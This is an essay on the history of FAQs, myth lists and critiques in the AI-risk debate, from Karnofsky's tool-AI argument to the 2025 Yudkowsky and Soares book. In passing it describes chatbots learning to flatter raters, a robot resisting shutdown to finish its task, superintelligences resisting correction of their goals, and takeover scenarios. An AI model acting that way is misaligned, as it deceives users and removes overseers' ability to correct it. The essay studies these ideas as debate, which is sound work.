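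In the entry on machine learning, Muehlhauser responded to some researchers' proposal that human judges rate thousands of actions and a machine learn morality from the ratings. He replied that the judges would disagree, that lessons from today's world might not apply in a transformed one, and that the machine might learn the wrong thing. He told the story of researchers who trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks. They had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the program learned to recognise cloudy weather. A reader complained that this was a textbook mistake that engineers routinely avoid, and so a poor illustration of a fundamental problem.

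The story is probably a legend, but the problem was real. Companies now train chatbots partly by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer, much as the FAQ described. This has worked better than the FAQ would lead readers to expect, but it has also failed in the way Muehlhauser described. Because raters often like flattery, models have learned to flatter people as well as help them.

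### Literalness and language models

Muehlhauser thought the simple plans failed because of two features any superintelligence would have. The first, "superpower", meant it would find methods so efficient that they would defy human expectations. The second, "literalness", meant it would do what its design implied and ignore what its designers hoped for.

Literalness combines two claims. The first is that a machine's behavior depends on its actual mechanisms, whatever its makers intended. This is true of every machine, including a neural network, whose mechanisms come from training. The second is Muehlhauser's claim that a superintelligence "will act only on precise specifications of rules and values", which was a guess about how people would build AI. Today's language models don't work like that. A user can ask one for a nice present for a difficult aunt and get sensible suggestions, although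 nobody has defined "nice" or "difficult" for it.

Kruel had raised this objection on LessWrong before such models existed. He argued that successful products get better over time at both understanding what people mean and doing it. He saw no reason why a machine should one day understand perfectly and then do something else.

The forecaster Matthew Barnett made a more careful version of the argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that people at MIRI had described it as hard to obtain a usable specification of what humans value, quoting a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares, by then MIRI's director, wrote that safely extracting human preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task". Barnett thought GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, was already fairly good at this, since it could tell people which outcomes were good or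 bad about as reliably as an average person. Barnett opens the post by saying that he is not accusing MIRI of having expected AIs to misunderstand human values, but many replies addressed that accusation anyway.

The main reply was that the worry had always been about what a system cares about, and that its understanding was never in doubt. Yudkowsky usually makes a comparison with evolution, since people can understand that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants and still use contraception. Soares added that GPT-4 had not surprised him, because around the beginning of 2022 he had predicted that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than others. A reader pointed out that Barnett was talking about a change since 2007, and that Soares might have changed his mind before 2022.

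Others said that the hard problems would begin only with systems at or above human level. Barnett then asked for a falsifiable prediction, namely a moral judgement that people can make but models would still be unable to make by, say, 2028. One commenter thought that by "human values" Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what they would want after ideal reflection. The second meaning is closer to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, and nobody can check a model's answers about it.

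Muehlhauser's text supports both sides. His remark about designers' hopes fits the reply about caring. So does another entry in the FAQ, where he wrote that a neural network would have no "slot" for a goal such as friendliness and would end up with some goal that is hard to predict, which is a good description of the problem developers have now. But he also wrote that philosophers and scientists had never explained happiness rigorously enough for programmers to use, and in his examples of people sitting blissfully in jars, the machine follows a bad definition. Barnett was right that this part of the problem has become easier. A language model can identify the jars as something nobody meant, and a programmer could use its answers in place of a definition.

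That judgement might still fail when a powerful AI searches for plans that score well. Suppose a model recognises every good plan but mistakes one bad plan in a thousand for an excellent one. Someone who shows it ten plans will hardly ever see a mistake. But an AI that searches through a million bad plans and a hundred good ones will find about a thousand bad plans and a hundred good ones rated excellent. If it picks one of these at random, the plan will be bad ten times out of eleven. Writers on LessWrong discussed a related difficulty, "edge instantiation", in which the highest-scoring option tends to be an extreme case that fits the definition of a goal but isn't what people wanted. So a model's good answers to ordinary moral questions are real progress, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if a much stronger system searched for whatever that model rates most highly.

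### Karnofsky's critique

On its blog, GiveWell (2010) published Holden Karnofsky's view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the discussion. But he did not think the Institute was a good place for donors to put their money. GiveWell's readers kept asking about it, and in May 2012 he explained his view at length on LessWrong.

Karnofsky began by restating the Institute's argument in his own words, as Goertzel had done, and divided it into six steps. He then set aside three familiar doubts: whether advanced AI would come soon enough to matter, whether it would be as powerful as the Institute believed, and whether it would attack humans when it could negotiate. On the last doubt, he argued that people are far cleverer than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but have not managed it and might well prefer an honest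 deal if mosquitoes could make one.

He set these doubts aside because people had already discussed them a fair amount and they did not seem decisive to him. If they had been the only objections, he would have thought the Institute's scenario likely enough to justify investment. Kruel, who exchanged emails with him about this, thought he was being much too generous.

The doubt about negotiation had come up two years earlier in the comments on Goertzel's post. One commenter appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading, because nobody has time to do everything. Others said this argument depended on two conditions that might not hold. The AI must gain more than it loses by dealing with slow humans, and it must not be able to turn its trading partners into something more useful.

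Karnofsky had read a very large proportion of what the Institute had published, and he focused on what he could not find there. This is some evidence that earlier discussion affected which objections a well-informed critic pressed, but it does not show that the lists in particular did. He had three main objections.

Karnofsky's first objection was that a supposedly Friendly AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if the Institute had a formal proof that its design was safe, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, who pointed out that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later discover that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong. An AI's designers could also choose the wrong values, or give it a faulty way of learning about the world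 that nobody notices until it has changed a great deal. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them, and that this plan could not be tested.

The second objection was that the Institute had ignored the difference between tools and agents. The third was that its scenario required a sudden jump from specialised software to general superintelligence. Karnofsky thought better tools would probably come first and make any theory developed before them useless. He had compared the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He also doubted that "intelligent" and "Friendly" would turn out to be separate properties. He argued that the only way to tell whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was intelligent was to see whether it helped people. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly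 and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

If the theory has less than a 10 per cent chance of mattering, and less than a 10 per cent chance of working when it does, the chance that it both matters and works is under 1 per cent. Karnofsky did not make this calculation, and he said he had no tight argument for his estimate in the first objection. But it shows how far his view was from the Institute's, even after he granted most of what the published lists had argued for.

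He also criticised the people at the Institute more fully than anyone had before. He argued that the Institute had few impressive endorsements, had passed up chances to test itself by making useful products, and seemed to think its staff unusually rational although they had achieved little to support that belief. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, and noted that the Institute's most prominent figures rejected it too.

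Karnofsky's criticism of the Institute's competence met the least resistance. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser said that after becoming director he had phoned the Institute's advisers, and most told him that nobody from the Institute had ever asked them for advice. It made him want to say that the Institute had tested "every method except the method of trying". Staff competence was a proper question for Karnofsky because he was deciding whether to recommend a charity, although objecting to the people making an argument is often a way of avoiding the argument.

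### How tool AI was supposed to work

The idea came out of a telephone call and a series of emails in 2011 between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supported the Institute. Karnofsky asked him to imagine a vastly more capable Google Maps. The program would:

1. work out what the user wants;
2. predict the result of each possible action from a fixed set of data;
3. score each result by how well it meets the user's wishes;
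4. display the best action, with its likely consequences, for the user to accept, change or ignore.

An agent would follow the first three steps and then carry out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers of ordinary software can choose either final step. The tool has no aim beyond the calculation, so it has no more reason to deceive its user than Google Maps does. People could then use the tool, along with experiments, to study how to build a safe agent.

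Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered". A day later, Tallinn argued that such a tool would be unstable, because anyone could attach a simple "master program" that repeatedly queries it for the next action and then carries that action out. In his example, the master program queries the tool for messages to send over the internet that would remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He also expected competing owners to be under enormous pressure not to leave their machines idle while a human decided what to do.

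Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. He thought this supported his point, since a greedy or malicious owner would have no use for research on Friendliness. Dario Amodei, a scientist also on the call who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, went further. Tallinn had compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said that there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different from what anybody expected, and that the steps people took to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

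Karnofsky's critique included a short list of replies to objections he had already heard. Some people had said that only a self-improving agent could become so intelligent, and he replied that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop. He answered the worry that a tool would take dangerous steps to collect data by saying that it could recommend collecting more and leave the decision to people. He wrote that if people built agents to win a race for power, the remedy was security against reckless builders, who would ignore a theory of Friendliness because it would slow them down.

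The last reply has turned out to be half right. Companies did race to build agents, and competition made them less cautious. But they also spent money on making those agents behave, partly because customers do not want an agent that ignores instructions.

### The Institute's replies

Yudkowsky answered the point about tools himself. He argued that designing a safe tool would take much the same skills as designing a safe agent, because most of the difficulty is in the first three steps. No machine could examine every possible action, just as Google Maps does not examine every possible route. A tool would have to search selectively, and what it found would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted. To beat human experts, it might have to invent and run new programs.

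Displaying the reasons for an answer is also a problem. A chess computer can recommend a move, but its full reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, the user may have to trust it without understanding why. Adding a rule that the user must find the answer convincing can make things worse. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports, with 99.999 per cent reliability, that he will soon die. He then kills himself, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

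When a commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* attributed to the Institute the view that no one can tell a sufficiently advanced tool from an agent, Yudkowsky said he did not believe it. He allowed that the two might differ somewhat in safety, but denied that the difference was large enough to eliminate the rest of the problem.

Karnofsky answered that programmers had repeatedly made complicated software understandable by giving it a good display. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings on Netflix. It combined 107 methods, and he doubted that anyone could say why it predicted what it did. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out, but neither of them checked. Neural networks have since proved opaque, which bears out Yudkowsky on this point.

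On the first objection, Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was very hard but questioned the figure of 90 per cent. He argued that human values are complicated, but only finitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could already know that a hundred brilliant people checking a design would miss something. A commenter replied that a finite problem can still be too hard, and mentioned that hackers had recently broken into Google's web browser by chaining fourteen bugs. The only answer anyone gave was that they hoped for more time.

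In response to the third objection, Muehlhauser said that Karnofsky had misunderstood the plan. The Institute wanted a team of experts who would work out, among other things, which research was likely to stay relevant, so its plan did not depend on one picture of the future. Karnofsky answered that the broader an organisation's mission is, the harder it is for donors to check its progress, and the more impressive its record needs to be. This was a good reply, because the Institute had made its plan harder to refute by making it less definite.

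### Was tool AI new?

Yudkowsky also defended the Institute for not having discussed tool AI before. He wrote that every critic had a different "obvious" solution, so it was unfair to expect the Institute to have answered each one in advance. Kurzweil's solution, for instance, was to merge humans with machines, and neither I. J. Good nor Marvin Minsky had thought of Karnofsky's.

This is a fair general point about the limits of objection lists, but it is less convincing about this objection, which people in the community plainly kept thinking of. Sotala had answered "pure advisors" in 2007. Yudkowsky had written a post about why an AI could not just answer questions, and Karnofsky quoted that post and found it vague. The 2011 FAQ describes a "question-answering oracle" in its entry on boxes, and Muehlhauser's outline for the longer FAQ includes an AI "that informs us but doesn't do anything".

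Karnofsky added an argument about goals. The published answers assumed that a question-answering machine would be an agent, either one that people had confined or one that wanted to give good answers. He argued that it didn't need to want anything, and pointed out that almost no existing software does. Omohundro's paper on the drives of AI systems could not settle the question, because it defined an AI as a system with goals. Although the proposal was old, Karnofsky's challenge to the standard assumption was new, and it may have been easier to overlook because the list already had a similar entry.

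### From tools to agents

The first widely used chatbots looked more like Karnofsky's tools than like the maximisers in the FAQ. Engineers then turned them into agents using a program very similar to Tallinn's master program. It prompts the model for the next step, carries out that step, feeds the result back to the model and repeats. As of 2026, such agents often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

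Karnofsky had told Tallinn that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car, and that connecting it to a car would be "neither easy nor tempting" to a reasonable person. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. The best forecast in the 2012 discussion came from a systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He said that he routinely wrote programs to answer a question, and once they did so reliably, he let them act with as little human input as possible. He called the move from question-answerer to tool to agent a "natural progression", and said the results still surprised him even after long experience.

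Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to deceive has also held up poorly, because a chatbot that only answers questions can still mislead people if its training rewarded answers they liked. But the change from tools to agents happened partly as he had recommended. Companies watched how people used the chatbots, corrected some of their faults and gave them more freedom in stages, which is closer to his programme of experiments than to switching on a single machine and relying on a proof that it was safe.

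In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and under his leadership Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, made it a priority. That year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, and it gave several million more in 2017. In 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, which is run by Amodei and sells agents.

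## Lists of myths and answers for the general public, 2014 to 2025

Muehlhauser wrote his 2011 FAQ for people who had already found the Singularity Institute's website. From 2014 the argument about AI risk reached a much larger audience. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates said that advanced AI worried them. Newspapers reported their warnings, often beside a picture of an armed robot. Many people first encountered the argument in a garbled form, so its defenders had to correct the press as well as answer objections.

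Readers also wanted to know who was behind the warnings. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* compared coverage of AI to "a carnival sideshow" and described a conference on AI safety that about 70 researchers attended in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The organiser, a non-profit started in 2014 called the Future of Life Institute, invited no reporters so that the researchers could speak freely, and would not release a full list of who came. The first question in the institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) is who wrote the institute's own open letter on AI, whereas Yudkowsky's 2001 FAQ had opened with the meaning of Friendliness.

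### Ten myths

In the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the aim was to clear away "boring pseudo-controversies" and leave room for real ones. The page covers ten beliefs, which fall into three of the seven classes:

- Feasibility and timing: superhuman AI will certainly arrive this century; it certainly won't; people who worry about it think it is only a few years away.
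- Motive or means to do harm: the danger is that machines will become conscious; that they will turn evil; that robots will attack; machines can't have goals; machines can't control humans.
- The people making the argument: only luddites worry about AI; supporting safety research is hugely controversial.

The two beliefs about people were not on Muehlhauser's list, and the Institute left out all of his "Can't we just" questions. It included speed, weapons and jobs only among the "interesting controversies", on which it said experts disagree.

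Some of the ten myths are errors of fact. One was that only luddites worried about AI, which was false because Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was worried. Certainty about dates was also a mistake, and the Institute had good examples of experts who had been wrong in each direction. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The founders of AI were too optimistic when they proposed in the 1950s that ten men could make a significant advance on language, abstraction and self-improvement in one summer.

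The entries on goals and control are closer to open disputes. The Institute argued that machines can have goals by citing a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour is easiest to explain as an attempt to hit something. This answers the claim that goals require consciousness. But engineers gave the missile its target, and many sceptics argue that a machine will not acquire dangerous goals that nobody gave it. The Institute also argued that machines could control people, because humans control tigers by being smarter. Karnofsky's mosquitoes are the obvious counterexample, since humans are far smarter than mosquitoes but have not got rid of them.

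The Institute also listed "Will we control intelligent machines or will they control us?" as an open controversy. This doesn't contradict its answer to the myth about control, because a machine that can control people may never do so. But a hurried reader could easily miss the difference, and calling an objection a "myth" encourages hurried reading. The label implies that the objection comes from ignorance, so readers have no reason to ask whether the answer is any good.

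### Proving that serious people were worried

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, had watched the demand for credentials grow. In 2007, he recalled in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, the complaint was that no real expert in AI agreed with them. In May 2015 he replied with a list of ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good. To get on it, a person had to meet three conditions:

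1. be a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers, or a very well respected scientist at a big company;
2. work on AI and machine learning;
3. have firmly and repeatedly backed the idea of "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI".

A single name is enough to refute the claim that no leading AI researcher is worried. But such a list can't show how common the worry is, because it leaves out everyone who fails the third condition. Ten names would be a fifth of the researchers who met the first two conditions if there were fifty of them, but half of one per cent if there were two thousand. Somebody could compile an equally distinguished list of researchers who aren't worried, and Alexander complained that journalists had been doing this.

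Another problem is that the "and/or" in the third condition lets in people who expected superintelligence without fearing it. The entry for the roboticist Hans Moravec is mostly a bookseller's description of a book in which he welcomes intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. The entries for Marcus Hutter and the robotics researcher Andrew Davison are mainly predictions. Seven of the ten entries contain a fairly clear warning, including the one for Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

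Two days later the Future of Life Institute published Krakovna's summary, *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015). Krakovna repeated the conditions but introduced the post as a "comprehensive review" of what prominent researchers thought, which it couldn't be because the people listed were chosen for their views.

A commenter on Slate Star Codex immediately raised the next objection, that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as optimists about life on Mars are more likely to study space. Alexander answered that nobody should dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave no one to trust. Another commenter replied that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but then people would have to examine the arguments themselves, which the critics who asked for experts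 had hoped to avoid.

The second half of Alexander's post is more original. He noticed that sceptics in the press kept making the same two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that only an idiot would demand a ban on AI research. He agreed with both and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory and probably the most vocal sceptic, had said people should think about precautions even if the danger was very unlikely and very distant. Alexander concluded that the two sides differed mainly over how soon to start preparing.

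That was a fair description of 2015, but the agreement depended on the worried side asking for so little. The Future of Life Institute compared a modest investment in safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. If a house worth £300,000 has a one in a thousand chance of burning down this year, £300 is a fair price for insuring it. The same calculation would not persuade the owner to move out. The Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* stated that society should speed up safety research and not impede AI. In 2023 the Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which someone who had agreed to the safety research could consistently reject.

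Advocates were sometimes reluctant to argue about expert opinion. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed AI researchers and argued that they did not regard superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Although their title disputed his claim about who was worried, they argued that Bostrom's book owed its influence to its explanation of the danger, which Etzioni had not addressed.

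### Alexander's "Superintelligence FAQ"

Alexander's 2016 "Superintelligence FAQ" loosely adapts Bostrom's book. He defined superintelligence in two sentences, then addressed the objection that it "sounds a lot like science fiction" by citing Legg, Hawking, Gates, Musk and Russell. Muehlhauser had defended the possibility of machine intelligence against Penrose, Searle and other philosophers. Alexander's FAQ mentions none of these philosophers and has no entry on present harms or regulation.

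He did restore the question of speed. In his example of a fast takeoff, an AI makes its first breakthrough in AI research after nine days, and each breakthrough shortens the wait for the next by about a tenth. The waits add up to

9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 days,

so an AI that starts on 1 January is making a breakthrough every second by the end of March. As with Sotala's series of ever-faster models, this assumes that each step is no harder than the last. Alexander's version is far more fragile, because it stops if each breakthrough takes just 11 per cent more work than the one before, whereas Sotala's can absorb almost 100 per cent more. He did call the scenario only one possibility, and acknowledged the risk of following a trend "off a cliff".

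He also answered the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had likened worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Alexander imagined 100 colonists whose number doubles every twenty years, on a planet that can support ten billion people, with nobody worrying until it is three-quarters full. He calculated that they would then have only six years to solve the problem. The correct figure is about eight, after more than five centuries of growth, but the error doesn't affect his point. However, the colonists would know their growth rate and their limit, whereas nobody knows either for AI.

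Alexander's best addition, near the end of the FAQ, is a scenario in which Google builds a superintelligence that does exactly what its chief executive wants, and the chief executive tells it to take over the world. Few earlier lists had mentioned that successful control could itself be dangerous. Alexander preferred an AI that believes in human morality and would refuse such an order from anybody. But he had also argued that a superintelligence would resist attempts to change its goals, so if its morality contained a mistake, its makers might be unable to correct it.

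Alexander tested a draft of the FAQ on his own readers. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes how he assigned about three thousand of them to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays, including the FAQ, argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a control, discussed whether we live in a simulation. Concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The four AI essays did not differ significantly, so he found no sign that answering objections one by one works better than ordinary prose. FAQ readers were somewhat underrepresented among people whose concern rose by three points or more.

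These readers were unusual in that only about 2 per cent had never heard of the debate and many admired Alexander's writing. One suggested that people had raised their scores out of politeness. The readers were most doubtful about a takeoff within a year of human-level AI, rating its likelihood at 4.8 out of ten before reading and 5.2 afterwards.

### Russell's three kinds of "but"

Stuart Russell had the credentials Alexander was looking for, and his objectors were often his own colleagues. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) includes a chapter on the debate. Yampolskiy recounts in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that Russell heard three kinds of objection from technical audiences. Some people denied that the problem was real. Others deflected it, saying that nobody could solve it, that something else mattered more or that it was best not to mention it. A third group offered an instant solution,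 such as putting the machine in a box, merging with it, working in human-machine teams or not giving it human goals like self-preservation.

Several of these objections come from people protecting their profession. Older lists answered outsiders who thought AI would never work, while Russell was answering AI researchers who said the same about their own field. He compared them to a bus driver who drives toward a cliff at full speed and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first. The comparison is unfair to a researcher who only wants better translation software, but it fits a field whose founders set out to match human intelligence.

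Russell also collected "instantly regrettable remarks", which he thought people would soon wish they hadn't made. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another was that machines have never killed millions of people and so never will, an argument that would also have implied in 1944 that the atomic bomb was safe. A third was that nobody worries about black holes appearing near the Earth. Russell replied that people would ask questions if physicists were trying to create one.

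He gave little weight to takeoff speed, which had dominated Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. He assumed only that machines would be very good at pursuing the objectives people give them, and that those objectives would leave something out. For example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

LeCun used the same example against the argument. He said that building such a single-minded robot would take engineers who were both extremely talented and extremely stupid. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2001 about the AI obsessed with the Riemann hypothesis. Yampolskiy replied that LeCun was ignoring research, meaning Omohundro's paper on AI drives. But the paper explained why an unrestrained planner would protect itself, and LeCun was predicting that engineers would restrain it, so a good reply would have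 to show that the obvious safeguards fail.

### Collecting every objection

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to collect all the objections. He grouped 35 into six categories of his own and listed another 25 that he might analyse later. The table sorts his 35 objections into the seven classes, next to the ten myths, though some placements are debatable.

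| Class | Future of Life Institute | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility and timing | 3 | 6 |
| Motive or means to do harm | 5 | 9 |
| Safety easy or impossible | 0 | 9 |
| Speed of change | 0 | 1 |
| Politics and regulation | 0 | 3 |
| Present harms and priorities | 0 | 2 |
| The people making the argument | 2 | 3 |
| None of these | 0 | 2 |

His list was the first of these to include at least one objection from every class. It also had two that fit no class, including "Let the Smarter Beings Win", the view that it would be good for superior machines to replace humanity. He answered that most people would disagree, which is probably true but does not address whether they are right.

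The answers became shorter as the list grew. Yampolskiy described the objection that bias, unemployment and opaque software should come before superintelligence, but did not answer it. To the broader objection that something else is more important, he replied that a safe superintelligence might solve all the other problems. This assumes that superintelligence can be made safe, which is the point in doubt. He dismissed regulation because laws against hacking and spam had worked badly, yet his conclusion suggested a temporary moratorium on research into general AI and a regulator for algorithms modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

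He did not describe some arguments because he thought their names showed how weak they were. Among these were "Einstein's Cat" and "Emus", from a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. Both are jokes, but they make a serious point that deserved an answer, which is that greater intelligence doesn't always give someone the means to get their way. A genius can't easily get an unwilling cat into a carrier, and in 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus.

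### Sceptics and deniers

Yampolskiy based his definition of "AI risk denial" on accounts of climate change denial. He defined it as unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He used "denier" only for people who deny that existing systems pose risks, and called those who doubt the risks of superintelligence "skeptics", because the evidence for those risks is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system. He also described sceptics as very smart and ethical people.

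The comparison is strongest on conflicts of interest. Tobacco companies told the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies dismissed climate concerns despite knowing better. AI researchers and executives likewise have salaries, shares and reputations that depend on building AI. This is a good reason to check what they say, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Yampolskiy acknowledged that he too would benefit if AI safety research flourished.

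The comparison with climate science fails on the evidence. Climate scientists can test their models against measured temperatures, and the great majority of specialists agree. Yampolskiy's consensus was largely among AI safety researchers, and he conceded that most mainstream AI researchers had been sceptical. He argued that these were the wrong experts, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put the emergency exits. That is a reasonable distinction, but people seldom take up AI safety unless they already think AI is dangerous, so a consensus among them is partly a result of who joins the field.

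He was also inconsistent about how much agreement matters. When sceptics said that most AI researchers were not worried, he replied that "you don't get to vote on reality or truth". He thought the opinions of non-experts should carry little weight, but passed on advice to mention Hawking and Gates when introducing the public to AI risk.

Yampolskiy proposed education as the remedy because he thought it difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. But Hanson, Goertzel and Karnofsky had studied that literature closely and rejected important parts. Someone who thinks of objectors as deniers tends to look for the cause of their error, but an objector may have found a gap in the argument, as Hanson did in 2008.

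### The answers published with the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI's communications team assembled a large online supplement with common questions and longer discussions for each chapter. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Resources for Introduction* that they did not expect anyone to read the whole supplement. A reader with an objection can look it up, or submit a new question if it isn't there.

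The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* refers readers back to the book for some questions. *Resources for Chapter 1* lists three of these. Two are about feasibility (whether machines can really become smarter than humans, and whether intelligence has a practical ceiling), and one asks for information. *Resources for Chapter 2* lists four. Three ask for information about how engineers make modern AI, and one asks how different from humans it could be, which bears on motive. An eighth question, on a separate page of the supplement, is about political strategy. None of the 21 objections in the 2001 FAQ were about feasibility or politics, and 13 were about whether AIs would have human-like qualities.

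Yudkowsky's account of AI has also changed. In 2001 he reassured people that a trait such as resentment would not appear in a program unless someone put it there. The second chapter of the 2025 book argues that AI companies grow their systems rather than craft them, so a system may have traits that nobody put there. The book uses the same fact to answer people who call AI "just another tool".

The page on strategy takes up an objection from people who already agree with the book but think it would be wiser to keep quiet about extinction and talk about job losses, terrorists using chatbots or the water that data centres consume. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argued that this is dishonest and that people notice. He thought it was probably also unnecessary, because elected officials he had met since 2023 took the danger seriously. He added that measures against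 deepfakes or terrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to start with easier subjects.

The argument from honesty is the strongest. Soares's impressions of officials are weaker evidence, since politicians who come to dinner to discuss AI are unlikely to be typical. He agreed that job losses and terrorism are real problems, but he was explaining why his allies should not use them to conceal their real concern. This does not answer the distraction objection, because its supporters think present harms should come first.

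Soares also listed endorsements. Alexander's 2015 list had consisted of AI researchers, but the seven people Soares quoted were mostly former officials, among them Ben Bernanke, who once ran the US Federal Reserve. The choice makes sense for a book that calls for government action. One of the seven, the retired general Jack Shanahan, said he was sceptical of the book's conclusion that AI was on course to cause extinction, but thought precautions were prudent.

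Two positions that earlier lists had disowned were now part of the case, so those lists would have misled readers about the movement's current views. The Future of Life Institute had called it a myth that people worried about AI thought superhuman AI was only a few years away. Soares now cited the heads of AI companies, who expected AI to outperform human researchers within one to four years, and said he did not know them to be wrong. Alexander had written that the movement's leaders agreed with sceptics in opposing bans, but Yudkowsky and Soares now wanted an international halt.

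The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* (February 2025) describes as a myth the idea that only future general AI is worth worrying about. In reply, it cites present harms, namely road deaths, biased decisions, disinformation and chatbots that encourage suicide, and calls for managing both present and future systems.

A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, took the 2025 book and its supplement seriously but thought the central claim remained unproven. The reviewer identified three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled, and perhaps could not: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The first two had been on objection lists since the 2000s. The third matters because weaker systems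 might cause accidents that frighten governments into acting, or might help researchers make stronger ones safe.

A defender could reply, as Shanahan's endorsement suggests, that governments don't have to settle these questions before taking precautions. That is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't justify the certainty of the book's title.

In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, another reader reported that the book had increased his concern, but that neither it nor the supplement had convinced him. He had started out believing, among other views, that technology companies are unlikely to kill everyone because doing so is unprofitable. That is a weak reason for comfort, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect a company to cause the disaster by mistake. The reviewer acknowledged that arguments strong enough to convince him might exist elsewhere.

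The careers charity 80,000 Hours put a section of critiques in the reading list for *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, its video about the book. The critiques include one by the philosopher Will MacAskill and "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", by Matthew Barnett and two colleagues. Unlike the earlier lists, this one lets viewers read the objections in the critics' own words.

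## What AI researchers objected when asked

David Krueger went to the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, largely because he feared AI could cause human extinction. He thought his new colleagues might have good reasons not to worry, or might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, he recalls that a few hoped AI would replace humanity, but most "hadn't really thought about it". When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI arrived, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

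The arguments became more serious after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, said that people were worried because they read too much science fiction. He sent the research group a radio interview in which he played down the danger. Krueger disagreed by email, and the thread drew 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. That example shows that size alone is not enough, but not that a large and well-designed system would be harmless. Bengio later changed his mind and became a prominent advocate of action against the risk.

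As Krueger remembers it, most of the mockery had given way to politeness by about 2016. Andrew Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars was at the dismissive end of mainstream opinion, but he at least gave a reason, that the problem was too distant. Krueger found other responses stranger. When he told people at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on, say, computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried too, they said not really, because they mostly thought about their own subject.

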